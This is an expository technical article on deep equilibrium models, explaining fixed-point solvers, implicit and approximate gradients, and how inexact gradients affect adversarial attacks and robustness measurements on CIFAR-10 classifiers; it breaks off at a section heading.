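# Inexact gradients and intermediate-state attacks on deep equilibrium models

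## What is a deep equilibrium model, and how is one attacked?

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network with one layer. It solves for the state that this layer leaves unchanged and bases its prediction on that state, whereas an ordinary deep network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) introduced the design for language modelling, and researchers have since used it for image classification, image segmentation and graph data.

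Like other image classifiers, DEQs are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Attackers usually find these inputs by following the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input. In a DEQ, this gradient comes from a separate calculation that is often approximate. If the approximate gradient points in a poor direction, the attack fails and the model looks more robust than it is.

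### From a stack of layers to an equation

A conventional network with L layers applies L different transformations, each with its own weights. In a weight-tied network every layer is the same function f, and the input x enters again at every step:

$$z_n = f(z_{n-1}; x), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

Here $z_n$ is the hidden state after n steps, a long vector of numbers, and a small classifier at the end turns the last state into a score for each class. By 2019 several weight-tied networks had come close to the best conventional ones on sequence tasks, and Bai and colleagues asked what happens as the number of repetitions grows without limit. For suitable choices of f, they observed, each further step changes the state less than the step before, and the state settles at a value $z^*$ that satisfies

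$$z^* = f(z^*; x).$$

Such a value is a fixed point of f. For example, if the state is a single number and f(z; x) = 0.5z + x with x = 1, then applying the layer repeatedly from z = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. The fixed point is 2, since 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2.

If only the settled value matters, we can find it with any method that solves the equation instead of repeating the layer. A DEQ is a network that uses a general-purpose equation solver to do this.

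DEQs were attractive because they take less memory to train. Training an ordinary network requires storing the output of every layer for the backward pass, so memory grows with depth. A DEQ needs to keep only the fixed point, the input and the layer itself, because one can compute the gradient directly from these, whatever path the solver took to reach the fixed point. In the 2019 experiments, a 70-layer weight-tied network (a TrellisNet) needed 24.7 GB on a standard language-modelling benchmark, while its equilibrium version needed 3.3 GB and had marginally better test performance. Bai and colleagues reported memory savings of up to 88% across their models. But the equilibrium models took 2.4 to 2.8 times as long to train as the layered networks they replaced, and about 1.7 times as long to run. The gradient's independence from the solver's path saves memory, but it also causes most of the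 problems with attacks.

### Solvers, and how to tell whether they have converged

The simplest solver is plain iteration: apply f, take the result as the new state, and repeat. Most DEQs use a faster solver, usually Broyden's method. Let g(z) = f(z; x) − z be the residual, the layer's output minus its input state. A fixed point is a state where the residual is zero. Newton's method would find one by computing the matrix of the residual's derivatives with respect to the state at each step, then inverting that very large matrix. Broyden's method instead maintains an estimate of the inverse. The estimate starts as minus the identity matrix, so the first full-sized step is the same as a step of plain iteration. After each step, the method uses little computation to correct the estimate so that it agrees with the change in the residual that the step produced.

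In the toy case, Broyden's method reaches the fixed point in two steps. The first goes from 0 to 1, as plain iteration does, and reduces the residual from 1 to 0.5. At that rate, another full unit would bring the residual to zero, so the second step goes to 2. Real layers are nonlinear and their states are large, so convergence is not this fast or exact in practice.

The solver stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or when it reaches a step limit. Bai and colleagues found that a limit of 30 steps was enough for competitive language modelling, but that performance collapsed when the tolerance was too loose. The solver also needed more steps as training went on, and they suspected that training was making the layer more sensitive to its own state and the fixed point harder to find.

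What happens when the allowance runs out matters a good deal here. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, a study that dates from 2022 and is the main source of measurements on this subject, gave their standard image classifiers only eight Broyden steps. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, explain, the model returns whatever state the solver holds after its last step and treats it as $z^*$. That last state is the *final state*, and the ones before it are *intermediate states*. Whether the final state is anywhere near a fixed point is a separate matter, and the usual test is the relative error:

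$$\frac{\lVert f(z;x) - z \rVert}{\lVert f(z;x) \rVert}.$$

The relative residual is zero at a true fixed point. A value near 1 means that applying the layer once more would change the state by about as much as the size of the new state, so the solver has not found an equilibrium in any useful sense. In the toy case, stopping plain iteration at 1.5 gives 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14.

The error is not guaranteed to become small, because the layer may have no fixed point, or the solver may fail to reach one that exists. For example, f(z) = z + 1 has no fixed point. f(z) = 2z + 1 has one at −1, but plain iteration from zero gives 1, 3, 7 and so on, and diverges, while Broyden's method reaches −1 on its second step. Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021) concede in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* that, for DEQs with an unrestricted layer, little can be said in general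 about whether fixed points exist or are unique. Practitioners rely on training tricks that make convergence likely.

*Monotone* DEQs are the exception, because their designers constrain the layer mathematically so that an equilibrium exists and the solver converges to it. This requires constructing the weights in a special and rather elaborate way. Most work on monotone models has focused on proving their robustness, with methods that do not scale well. The models discussed below are general DEQs, which have no such guarantee, so a solver that converges on the original input may fail to converge after an attacker changes it.

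### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The standard dataset for testing these attacks is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The standard limit on how much the attacker may change a photograph is an *l-infinity budget of 8/255*. Each colour value of each pixel is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8. The resulting picture looks the same to a person.

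Within this budget the attacker looks for the change that most increases the model's loss, the number that measures how wrong the prediction is. The workhorse is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget. With ten steps of size 2/255, the settings Yang and colleagues used in 2022, the attack is called PGD-10. Ten such steps could cover 20/255 in a straight line, so the attack can cross the whole budget and turn back if an early step went the wrong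 way.

The most widely used defence is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the loss on the original images, one minimises it on the worst images an attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

Here θ is the model's weights and ε is the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) approximate the inner maximum by running PGD on each training batch. Because the attack is part of training, a weak attack means the model trains on weak adversarial examples.

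*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Finding an adversarial example proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the accuracy under the best possible attack. If the measurement comes from a single, badly tuned attack, it can be far too high.

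*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to reduce this problem. AutoAttack combines four attacks whose settings are fixed in advance, so evaluators can't tune them badly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, each maximizing a different loss. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining them helps because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images.

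The fourth member, SQUARE, is of special interest for DEQs because it uses no gradients. The attacker submits an image and reads the score the model gives each class. At each step, SQUARE picks a random square patch of the image, changes its colours by the full amount the budget allows, and keeps the change if the loss increases. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) points out that inaccurate gradients cannot affect a method that doesn't use them. When a model's gradients are reliable, attacking without them should be harder because the attacker has less information.

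### Gradient obfuscation

A model can have gradients that are useless to an attacker without being robust, so that PGD fails to find its adversarial examples. This is called gradient obfuscation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient obfuscation. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

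They distinguish three mechanisms. A gradient may be missing or incorrect because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. It may be random because the defence injects noise at test time. Or it may explode or vanish, typically because the defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. A DEQ's solver also works in a loop, but standard practice does not differentiate through the loop, so its gradient is better described as incorrect than as exploding.

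One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255. Adversarial images made for a different model, with no access to the defended one, lowered accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then ran the defended model unchanged but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%.

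The attacker in that example also used an inexact gradient, and it worked very well. Athalye and colleagues found that slightly wrong gradients were generally still good enough, though the attack needed more steps. Whether an inexact gradient protects a model or spoils an evaluation therefore depends on the approximation and where it is computed.

They also listed five symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

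1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack, which works without the model's gradients, does better than a white-box attack, which has full access to the model. More information should never hurt the attacker.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Any classifier should drop to zero if the attacker may replace the picture entirely.
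4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget does not give the attacker more success.

These signs are evidence of a problem, but their absence does not show that a model is free of it, as Athalye and colleagues warned. Evaluators still began to use the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it misses some cases and cannot be conclusive. They discuss defences that add random noise, but the same reasoning applies to any model.

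The better safeguard is an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. For a DEQ, that includes the solver. A ready-made PGD attack takes its gradient at the final state and doesn't use the solver's intermediate states, so Yang and colleagues describe it as working in a gray-box setting, where the attacker has the weights but ignores part of the computation. An adaptive attack should include the solver even if this takes more computation. As Athalye and colleagues argue, a defence is no more robust if it only increases the time needed to find each adversarial example from one second to ten.

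### Ordinary equilibrium models are not robust

A DEQ can be vulnerable to changes in its input even when its fixed points are stable. A fixed point that the solver reaches reliably is an attractor, so a small disturbance to the state dies away over the following steps. This gave some reason to hope that DEQs would resist attack by construction, but an attacker changes the input, which changes the fixed point. For example, with f(z; x) = 0.9z + x, every disturbance to the state shrinks by a tenth at each step, but the fixed point is 10x, so a small change to x moves the fixed point ten times as far.

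Gurumurthy and colleagues mainly wanted speed. Attacking a DEQ with PGD means solving for a new fixed point at every step, so they merged the two loops, updating the state, the gradient estimate and the input image together. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 80 steps of the merged procedure took 1.4 seconds per image, while 20 steps of PGD took 4.4 seconds. Their small CIFAR-10 model, trained in the normal way, classified 78.47% of images correctly without an attack and 2.38% under PGD. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to 37.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 54.91%.

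These numbers are not directly comparable with results at 8/255, because Gurumurthy and colleagues used an l2 budget of 1, which limits the overall length of the change rather than the change to each value. An attacker may take one colour value from black to full brightness, but may not shift all 3,072 values by 8/255 at once, which would be a change of length about 1.7.

Their MNIST results were an early sign of the measurement problem. The normally trained model kept 80.1% accuracy under PGD but 65.88% under the merged attack, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness by about 14 points. On CIFAR-10, PGD was slightly stronger, so neither attack was reliably the stronger one.

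In their 2022 study, Yang and colleagues trained a DEQ without adversarial examples. It had about 10 million parameters, roughly as many as the ResNet-18 image classifier. They then attacked it with ready-made PGD-10 at the standard budget and measured the accuracy of every state the solver passed through. They could do this because all the states of a DEQ have the same shape, so the final classifier accepts any of them.

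| Solver state | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 38.81 | 2.00 |
| $z_2$ | 82.62 | 0.00 |
| $z_3$ | 89.63 | 0.00 |
| $z_4$ | 91.77 | 0.00 |
| $z_5$ | 92.08 | 0.00 |
| $z_6$ | 92.29 | 0.00 |
| $z_7$ | 92.39 | 0.00 |
| $z_8$ (final) | 92.53 | 0.00 |

The ready-made attack reduces accuracy at the final state from 92.53% to zero. Accuracy also falls to zero at every intermediate state except the first, which keeps 2% but is a poor classifier even without an attack. The study reports no error bars, but they would hardly matter for a drop this large. Taking the gradient only at the final state was enough to attack a model with normal training.

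Even here the choice of gradient made a difference. Yang and colleagues attacked the same final state with two approximate gradients. One, computed by running a few extra steps of the layer and differentiating through them, again reduced accuracy to 0%. The other, built up gradually alongside the forward solver, left accuracy at 8.90%. Since the first attack broke every image the model could classify, the entire 8.90% is measurement error.

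## How is the gradient of an equilibrium model computed?

Bai and colleagues computed the gradient of a DEQ by *implicit differentiation*, which means differentiating the equation z* = f(z*; x). Differentiating the solver step by step would use up the memory that the design saves, unless each step is reversible, as in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025).

### Differentiating the fixed-point equation

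Suppose the input changes by a tiny amount dx. The fixed point moves by some amount dz*, and the equation must still hold afterwards. The layer's output changes for two reasons, because its input image changed and because its state changed:

$$dz^* = J\,dz^* + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx.$$

Here J is the Jacobian of the layer with respect to the state, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output value changes with the j-th state value. The matrix ∂f/∂x does the same for the input. Both describe the layer at the fixed point. Since dz* appears on both sides, we collect it on the left and solve:

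$$(I - J)\,dz^* = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx \quad\Longrightarrow\quad dz^* = (I-J)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx.$$

The loss L depends on the input only through the fixed point, so it changes by the inner product of its gradient in the state, $\nabla_z L$, with dz*:

$$dL = (\nabla_z L)^\top (I-J)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx.$$

The input gradient is the column vector whose inner product with dx gives dL. Transposing everything in front of dx gives

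$$\nabla_x L = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} (I-J)^{-\top}\, \nabla_z L,$$

where the exponent −⊤ stands for the transpose of the inverse. This is the *exact gradient*. Read from right to left, the first factor is the loss's sensitivity to the state. The inverse accounts for feedback, because any change in the state goes through the layer again and changes the state further. The last factor carries the result to the pixels.

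Bai and colleagues proved the formula for the gradient with respect to both the weights and the input. Training uses the version with ∂f/∂θ as the last factor, and PGD uses the version above, so an attacker can also use any shortcut invented for training.

For the toy layer f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, J is 0.5 and the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If 0.9 replaces 0.5, it gives 10. Both match the derivatives of the fixed points, 2x and 10x.

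The formula relies on the implicit function theorem. *Implicitly Defined Layers in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) states that if the layer is continuously differentiable and I − J is invertible at the solution, the fixed point is a differentiable function of the input in some neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't require that a particular solver can reach the fixed point. For f(z; x) = 2z + x, where plain iteration diverges, the formula still gives the correct slope, 1/(1 − 2) = −1. For f(z; x) = z + x, I − J is zero, so the formula doesn't apply.

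### The adjoint state and its solver

In practice, researchers don't compute the inverse because the matrix is too large. In *SHINE*, Ramzi, Mannel and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier whose state has 50,000 values, so its J has 2.5 billion entries for each image. The time needed to invert such a matrix grows with the cube of the state's size, and the memory needed to store it grows with the square (*Efficient Training of Deep Equilibrium Models*, 2023).

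But the gradient needs only one vector, the product of the inverse with $\nabla_z L$. Call it u, the *adjoint state*. Multiplying $u = (I-J)^{-\top}\nabla_z L$ by $(I-J)^\top$ and rearranging gives

$$u = J^\top u + \nabla_z L, \qquad \nabla_x L = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} u.$$

So u is also a fixed point, but of a linear map. *TorchDEQ* (2023), which describes a software library for these models, calls this a "mirror" system, and the backward pass runs its own solver on it. Each solver step needs the product of J⊤ with a vector. Automatic differentiation computes this product without forming J, using about as much computation as one backward pass through the layer. Memory use stays constant regardless of the number of solver steps.

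Bai and colleagues also used Broyden's method for the backward solve, with a tolerance a thousand times stricter than the forward one during training. It still needed far fewer steps, which they attributed to the system being linear. Even so, it took a lot of computation. *On Training Implicit Models* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier models used over 30 Broyden iterations in the backward pass, and that a small state-of-the-art equilibrium model could take weeks to train on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million photographs, with eight GPUs, whereas conventional networks usually took days.

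The two solvers have separate step limits, and the notation (8/7) stands for 8 forward and 7 backward steps.

### When either solver stops early

The simplest approximation is to stop the backward solver before it converges. Suppose it stops at a vector $\hat u$ and leaves a residual $r = J^\top \hat u + \nabla_z L - \hat u$. Subtracting the two equations shows how far off it is:

$$u - \hat u = (I-J)^{-\top} r.$$

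The inverse amplifies the error as well as the gradient. If J is 0.9, a residual of 0.01 means an error of 0.1. A model with strong feedback therefore needs a more accurate backward solve than one with weak feedback, but a fixed step limit does not adjust for this.

Stopping the forward solver early causes a different error, which a better backward solver can't remove. The formula requires J, ∂f/∂x and $\nabla_z L$ at the fixed point, but the software evaluates them at whatever state the forward solver returned. For example, f(z; x) = x + z²/4 with x = 0.75 has a fixed point at z = 1, where J is 0.5 and the fixed point's true slope with respect to x is 2. If the solver stops after one plain step from zero, it returns z = 0.75, where J is 0.375, and an exact backward solve gives 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6. This matches neither the fixed point's slope nor the slope of the state the model used, which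 is 1 because one step from zero gives x itself.

In the literature, "exact gradient" means the gradient given by implicit differentiation, which is exact only when both the forward and backward solvers converge. Bai and colleagues wrote that, for this reason, the forward tolerance should ideally be as small as possible.

### The Neumann series and the one-step gradient

If we solve the adjoint equation by plain iteration from zero, the first step gives $\nabla_z L$, the second gives $\nabla_z L + J^\top \nabla_z L$, and after k steps we have

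$$u_k = \big(I + J^\top + (J^\top)^2 + \dots + (J^\top)^{k-1}\big)\nabla_z L.$$

These are the first k terms of the *Neumann series*, the matrix version of 1/(1 − a) = 1 + a + a² + …. The cost is k vector–Jacobian products, counting the last one that carries the result to the input, and memory doesn't grow with k. The part that is missing has a simple form:

$$u - u_k = (J^\top)^k u.$$

If J is 0.9, each term reduces the error by 10%, so the sum of the first five terms is still 59% below the exact value. If J has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, the terms generally grow and the series diverges, even though the exact gradient may exist.

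Keeping only the first term replaces the inverse by the identity matrix:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_z L.$$

This is the *one-step gradient*. In *JFB*, Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021) named the method Jacobian-free backpropagation and showed that it amounts to finding the fixed point, applying the layer once more, and differentiating only that last application, with its input state treated as a constant. This requires one backward pass through one layer and no linear system. It also permits layers with batch normalization, which is common and which they say Jacobian-based backpropagation rules out.

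The method drops all the feedback. For f(z; x) = 0.9z + x, it gives 1 for the derivative of the equilibrium with respect to x, but the correct value is 10. Fung and colleagues proved that a step along the one-step gradient still lowers the training loss if the layer is a contraction (it brings any two states closer together) and a condition on the derivatives with respect to the weights holds. They didn't enforce the second condition in their experiments but still found training effective.

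### Damping, and the choice of k and λ

Geng and colleagues gave the name *phantom gradient* to two substitutes, and both use *damping*. They replace the layer by a mixture of its output and its input,

$$f_\lambda(z; x) = \lambda f(z; x) + (1-\lambda) z, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1,$$

which has exactly the same fixed points as f. Its Jacobian is $D = \lambda J + (1-\lambda) I$. The damped Neumann gradient takes k terms of the new series:

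$$u_{k,\lambda} = \lambda\big(I + D^\top + \dots + (D^\top)^{k-1}\big)\nabla_z L, \qquad u - u_{k,\lambda} = (D^\top)^k u.$$

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary series, and with k = 1 as well it is the one-step gradient.

A toy layer with three separate state values shows what the two settings do. Each value has its own equation, f(z; x) = az + x, with a equal to 0.5, 0.9 and −0.9. The loss gradient is 1 for all three, and the input gradient equals u.

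| Method | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.53 |
| One-step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 terms, λ = 1 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 0.84 |
| 5 terms, λ = 0.5 | 1.53 | 2.26 | 0.53 |
| 20 terms, λ = 1 | 2.00 | 8.78 | 0.46 |
| 20 terms, λ = 0.5 | 1.99 | 6.42 | 0.53 |

The approximations change the direction of the gradient as well as its length. The exact gradient lies mostly along the second input, while the one-step gradient weights all three inputs equally. Adding terms improves the approximation in every case. Damping slows convergence where a is positive, because it pushes D closer to 1. Where a is negative, damping stops the terms from alternating in sign, and the sum converges almost immediately. Damping can also make a divergent series converge, though not when a is above 1. With a = −1.5, the undamped terms grow in size (1, −1.5, 2.25), whereas with λ = 0.5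 the sum converges to the correct value of 0.4. If λ is very small and k is modest, D is close to the identity and the result points in nearly the same direction as the one-step gradient.

Geng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and conditioning. A badly conditioned matrix stretches some directions far more than others, which can turn small input errors into large output errors. Raising k makes the estimate more precise but worsens the conditioning, since the condition number of $D^k$ grows exponentially. Lowering λ improves the conditioning, because the added identity matrix evens out the stretching, but makes the estimate less precise. In a synthetic test, they fixed the layer's contraction factor at 0.9 and solved for the fixed point to a relative error below 10⁻⁵. The cosine similarity between phantom and exact gradients tended to rise with k, and a small λ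 tended to slow the rise. Their only guidance for choosing λ is to watch the validation loss early in training, and they list this tuning as the method's main limitation.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models*, found a case where adding a term to the Neumann gradient makes training worse. Their model is a single number y that satisfies y = θ₁x + θ₂y, and the target is y = x. For this model, the k-term Neumann gradient equals the exact gradient multiplied by $1 - \theta_2^k$. With two terms, the multiplier falls to zero as θ₂ approaches −1. From one starting point, training with two terms moves toward θ₂ = −1 and stalls there with the loss above zero, even though the fixed point is computed exactly throughout. One term, three terms, and two terms with λ = 0.5 all reach zero loss from the same start.

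### Unrolling from the final state

The second phantom gradient differentiates a short piece of computation that is actually carried out. Take the state the solver returned as $h_0$, apply the damped layer k more times to get $h_1, \dots, h_k$, compute the loss from $h_k$, and backpropagate through these k steps only, holding $h_0$ constant. Writing D(h) for the damped Jacobian at state h, the chain rule gives

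$$\nabla_x L \approx \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big|_{h_t}\Big)^{\!\top} D(h_{t+1})^\top \cdots D(h_{k-1})^\top\, \nabla_z L(h_k),$$

where the term for t = k − 1 has no D factors. It takes very little code, since the programmer runs the solver without recording it, adds a loop of k layer applications, and leaves the rest to automatic differentiation. The price is memory for k steps, where the Neumann form needs memory for one.

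If $h_0$ is an exact fixed point, every $h_t$ equals z*, all the D matrices are the same, and the sum becomes the damped Neumann gradient. Away from a fixed point, the two gradients differ because the Neumann form evaluates every D at the state where the solver stopped, while the unrolled form evaluates each D at the updated state. In the example f(z; x) = x + z²/4 with x = 0.75, both methods give 1.5 with two undamped terms at the true fixed point. If the solver stops at 0.75, the Neumann form gives 1 + 0.375 = 1.375. The unrolled form first moves the state to 0.89 and gives about 1.445, somewhat nearer the true slope of 2.

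Unlike the others, the unrolled gradient is the true gradient of the loss after k extra steps from a fixed starting state. Geng and colleagues note that a Neumann gradient with more than one term, or an implicit gradient from unconverged solvers, is not the gradient of any forward computation. They also saw a difference in training. With the Neumann form, the largest eigenvalue of J could grow unchecked, the higher powers of J exploded, and accuracy fell for large k. With unrolling, that eigenvalue stayed stable and a wide range of k worked. They suggest that unrolling implicitly regularizes J, but this is an interpretation of the training curves that they did not prove.

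### Reusing the solver's own estimate

Broyden's method spends the forward pass building an estimate of an inverse Jacobian, and Ramzi and colleagues proposed using it again. Let H be the estimate when the forward solver stops. It approximates the inverse of J − I, the Jacobian of the residual, so a change of sign gives what the backward pass needs:

$$u \approx -H^\top \nabla_z L.$$

H is minus the identity plus a small number of simple corrections, so multiplying by it takes only a few inner products and no backward iteration. In the toy case f(z; x) = 0.5z + x with x = 1, H is already −2 after the solver's first step, and the formula gives the exact gradient of 2.

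SHINE is less well suited to large states, because each solver step corrects H in only one direction and there are 50,000 directions. In the directions the solver never explored, H is still minus the identity, and SHINE reduces to the one-step gradient. *Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2020) introduced the image classifiers that most of this work uses, and its version of Broyden's method also discards the oldest corrections when its memory is full. Ramzi and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the exact gradient if the solver converges and its steps keep covering all directions evenly. They call the second assumption strong, and cite earlier numerical work on Broyden's method in which it failed every time.

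The SHINE paper also tests steering the solver with extra corrections along the direction of $\nabla_z L$. These give a convergence guarantee without the strong assumption but require more computation. On ImageNet, this variant's performance dropped sharply at the start, and the main comparison omits it. The paper keeps two safeguards. The first starts an ordinary backward solve from the SHINE estimate and runs it for a few steps. The second replaces the SHINE vector with the one-step vector if the SHINE vector is more than 1.3 times as long, because unusually long estimates had turned out to point in poor directions. On ImageNet, the second safeguard took effect for 2 images in 32,000.

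On CIFAR-10, over five random seeds, SHINE cut backward-pass time almost tenfold, kept accuracy competitive with a ResNet-18 at 92.9%, and slightly outperformed the one-step gradient. On ImageNet, with a single seed, the plain versions of both methods lost significant accuracy, and a few refinement steps recovered part of it. Running the ordinary backward solver for a limited number of steps, without either method's estimate as a starting point, did worse.

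These results came even though the forward solver never converged in practice, so the estimate might be far from the true gradient, as Ramzi and colleagues write. They conjecture that averaging over a batch of images cancels much of the error. An attacker changing one image has no batch to average over, so good training results are weak evidence that a gradient is good enough for an attack. Later attacks nevertheless borrowed the idea of sharing the inverse.

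### Why training uses inexact gradients

Speed is the main reason, and in 2021 Geng and colleagues reported that it need not cost accuracy. They trained the same models with the exact gradient and with five damped unrolled steps:

| Task | Exact gradient | Unrolled phantom gradient | Training speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.8% | 95.0% | 1.4× |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 75.3% | 75.7% | 1.7× |
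| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 24.0 | 25.7 | 1.7× |

The CIFAR-10 gain of 1.2 points is much larger than the run-to-run spread of about 0.2. On ImageNet, the backward pass became 12 times faster, but the overall speed-up is smaller because the forward solve takes as long as before. The language-modelling result was worse with the phantom gradient, and the gap closed only when training included a penalty on the size of J. The methods performed about equally on two of three graph datasets.

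Part of the benefit comes early in training, when the layer is still poor and the solver can't find an accurate fixed point. Exact-gradient training handles this stage with a separate warm-up in which the model runs as an ordinary weight-tied network. Without the warm-up, a small CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.3% and varied much more between runs. Unrolled steps remove the need for a separate warm-up because they refine the solver's rough state and the model is trained through those steps. Geng and colleagues also suggest that a slightly wrong gradient may act like the moderate noise that helps other networks generalize.

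In a less favorable comparison from 2026, Dandapanthula and Ramdas trained a small multiscale DEQ on CIFAR-10 with each of five backward rules, allowing at most 22 forward Broyden steps.

| Backward rule | Test accuracy | Relative error of the final state |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 81.61% | 0.016 |
| Neumann, 2 terms | 83.01% | 0.036 |
| Neumann, 3 terms | 60.00% | 0.932 |
| Neumann, 2 terms, λ = 0.5 | 71.94% | 1.147 |
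| Unrolled, 5 steps, λ = 0.5 | 85.33% | 0.118 |

These are single runs with untuned settings, so differences of a point or two mean little. The two failures are too large to explain this way, and in both the solver had stopped finding fixed points. The choice of gradient affected the layer that was learned, which in turn determined whether the forward solver could converge.

To separate the two effects, they also took trained weights, solved for the fixed point very accurately and compared a single update under each rule. The two-term gradient differed from the exact one by 74% to 95% of the exact gradient's length, and the three-term gradient by 91% to 149%. Yet the three-term update reduced the loss 1.17 to 1.25 times as much as the two-term update. At least in these five comparisons, a gradient's closeness to the exact one did not determine how much a step reduced the loss.

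Later work also uses one-step gradients in models that do not solve for an equilibrium. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) trains a recurrent network with two interacting modules this way and cites the theory of DEQs as justification. *Less is More* (2025) objects that the network is unlikely to have reached a fixed point, because it makes only four recursions before applying the approximation and its states are still changing at that point. The Tiny Recursion Models proposed in *Less is More* use neither the fixed-point theorem nor the one-step gradient.

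## When does an approximate gradient mislead an attacker?

An approximation that works for training may fail for an attack, because PGD has no batch of images to average over and keeps only the sign of the gradient at each colour value. Let g be the true gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and ĝ the attacker's estimate of it. A small step of size ε along the signs of ĝ changes the loss by

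$$\varepsilon \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i) \;=\; \varepsilon\Big(\sum_i |g_i| \;-\; 2\!\!\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\!\! |g_i|\Big),$$

where the last sum runs over the entries in which ĝ has the wrong sign.

Errors in length are therefore harmless. For f(z; x) = 0.9z + x, the one-step gradient is ten times too short, but its sign is right, so PGD takes the correct step. Some errors in direction are harmless too. In the three-value toy layer of the previous section, the exact gradient was (2, 10, 0.53) and the one-step gradient was (1, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity (the inner product divided by both lengths, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles) is only 0.71, but all three signs agree, so the attacks are identical.

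A wrong sign at one entry reduces the attack's first-order increase in loss by twice the size of the true gradient there, per unit of step size. An attacker can have the right sign at 90% of the pixels and still lower the loss if the other 10% account for more than half of the gradient's total absolute value.

### Three sources of error

An attacker's estimate can go wrong in three separate ways.

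**Forward error.** The solver stops before the fixed point, and the software evaluates the gradient formula at whatever state it has. The relative error does not directly measure how far away the fixed point is. For a linear layer, the distance left to travel is

$$z^* - z = (I-J)^{-1}\big(f(z;x) - z\big),$$

so if J is 0.95, the state is 20 times as far from the fixed point as its residual suggests.

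**Backward error** comes from stopping the backward calculation early, even if the forward state is exact. The one-step gradient, a Neumann sum with a few terms and a Broyden solve with a low step limit all have this error. It normally shrinks as the backward pass uses more terms or steps.

A **function error** occurs when the gradient is correct, but for a different function from the one under attack. A deployed DEQ classifies the state that its solver returns after, for example, eight Broyden steps, and computing that state's true gradient requires differentiating through all eight. The exact gradient is the gradient of the fixed point. The unrolled phantom gradient is the gradient of the state after a few more damped steps, with the solver's state held constant. If the solver converges for every image near the one under attack, the deployed function and the fixed point coincide and the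 error vanishes. It returns if the defender predicts from an earlier state while the attacker keeps using the gradient at the final one.

The earlier example f(z; x) = x + z²/4, in which the solver stopped after one plain step, has both forward and function error. The implicit formula gave a slope of 1.6 instead of the fixed point's 2, which is forward error. The deployed model, which stops after one step, has a slope of 1, so even the fixed point's correct slope is twice what the attacker needs, which is function error. The one-step gradient, usually the crudest approximation, gives exactly 1 here. A better approximation of the fixed point's gradient is therefore not always a better guide to the deployed model.

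### Two theorems about uphill directions

Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, an approximate gradient still points in roughly the right direction. Both results below concern gradients with respect to the weights, because the researchers wanted to train models.

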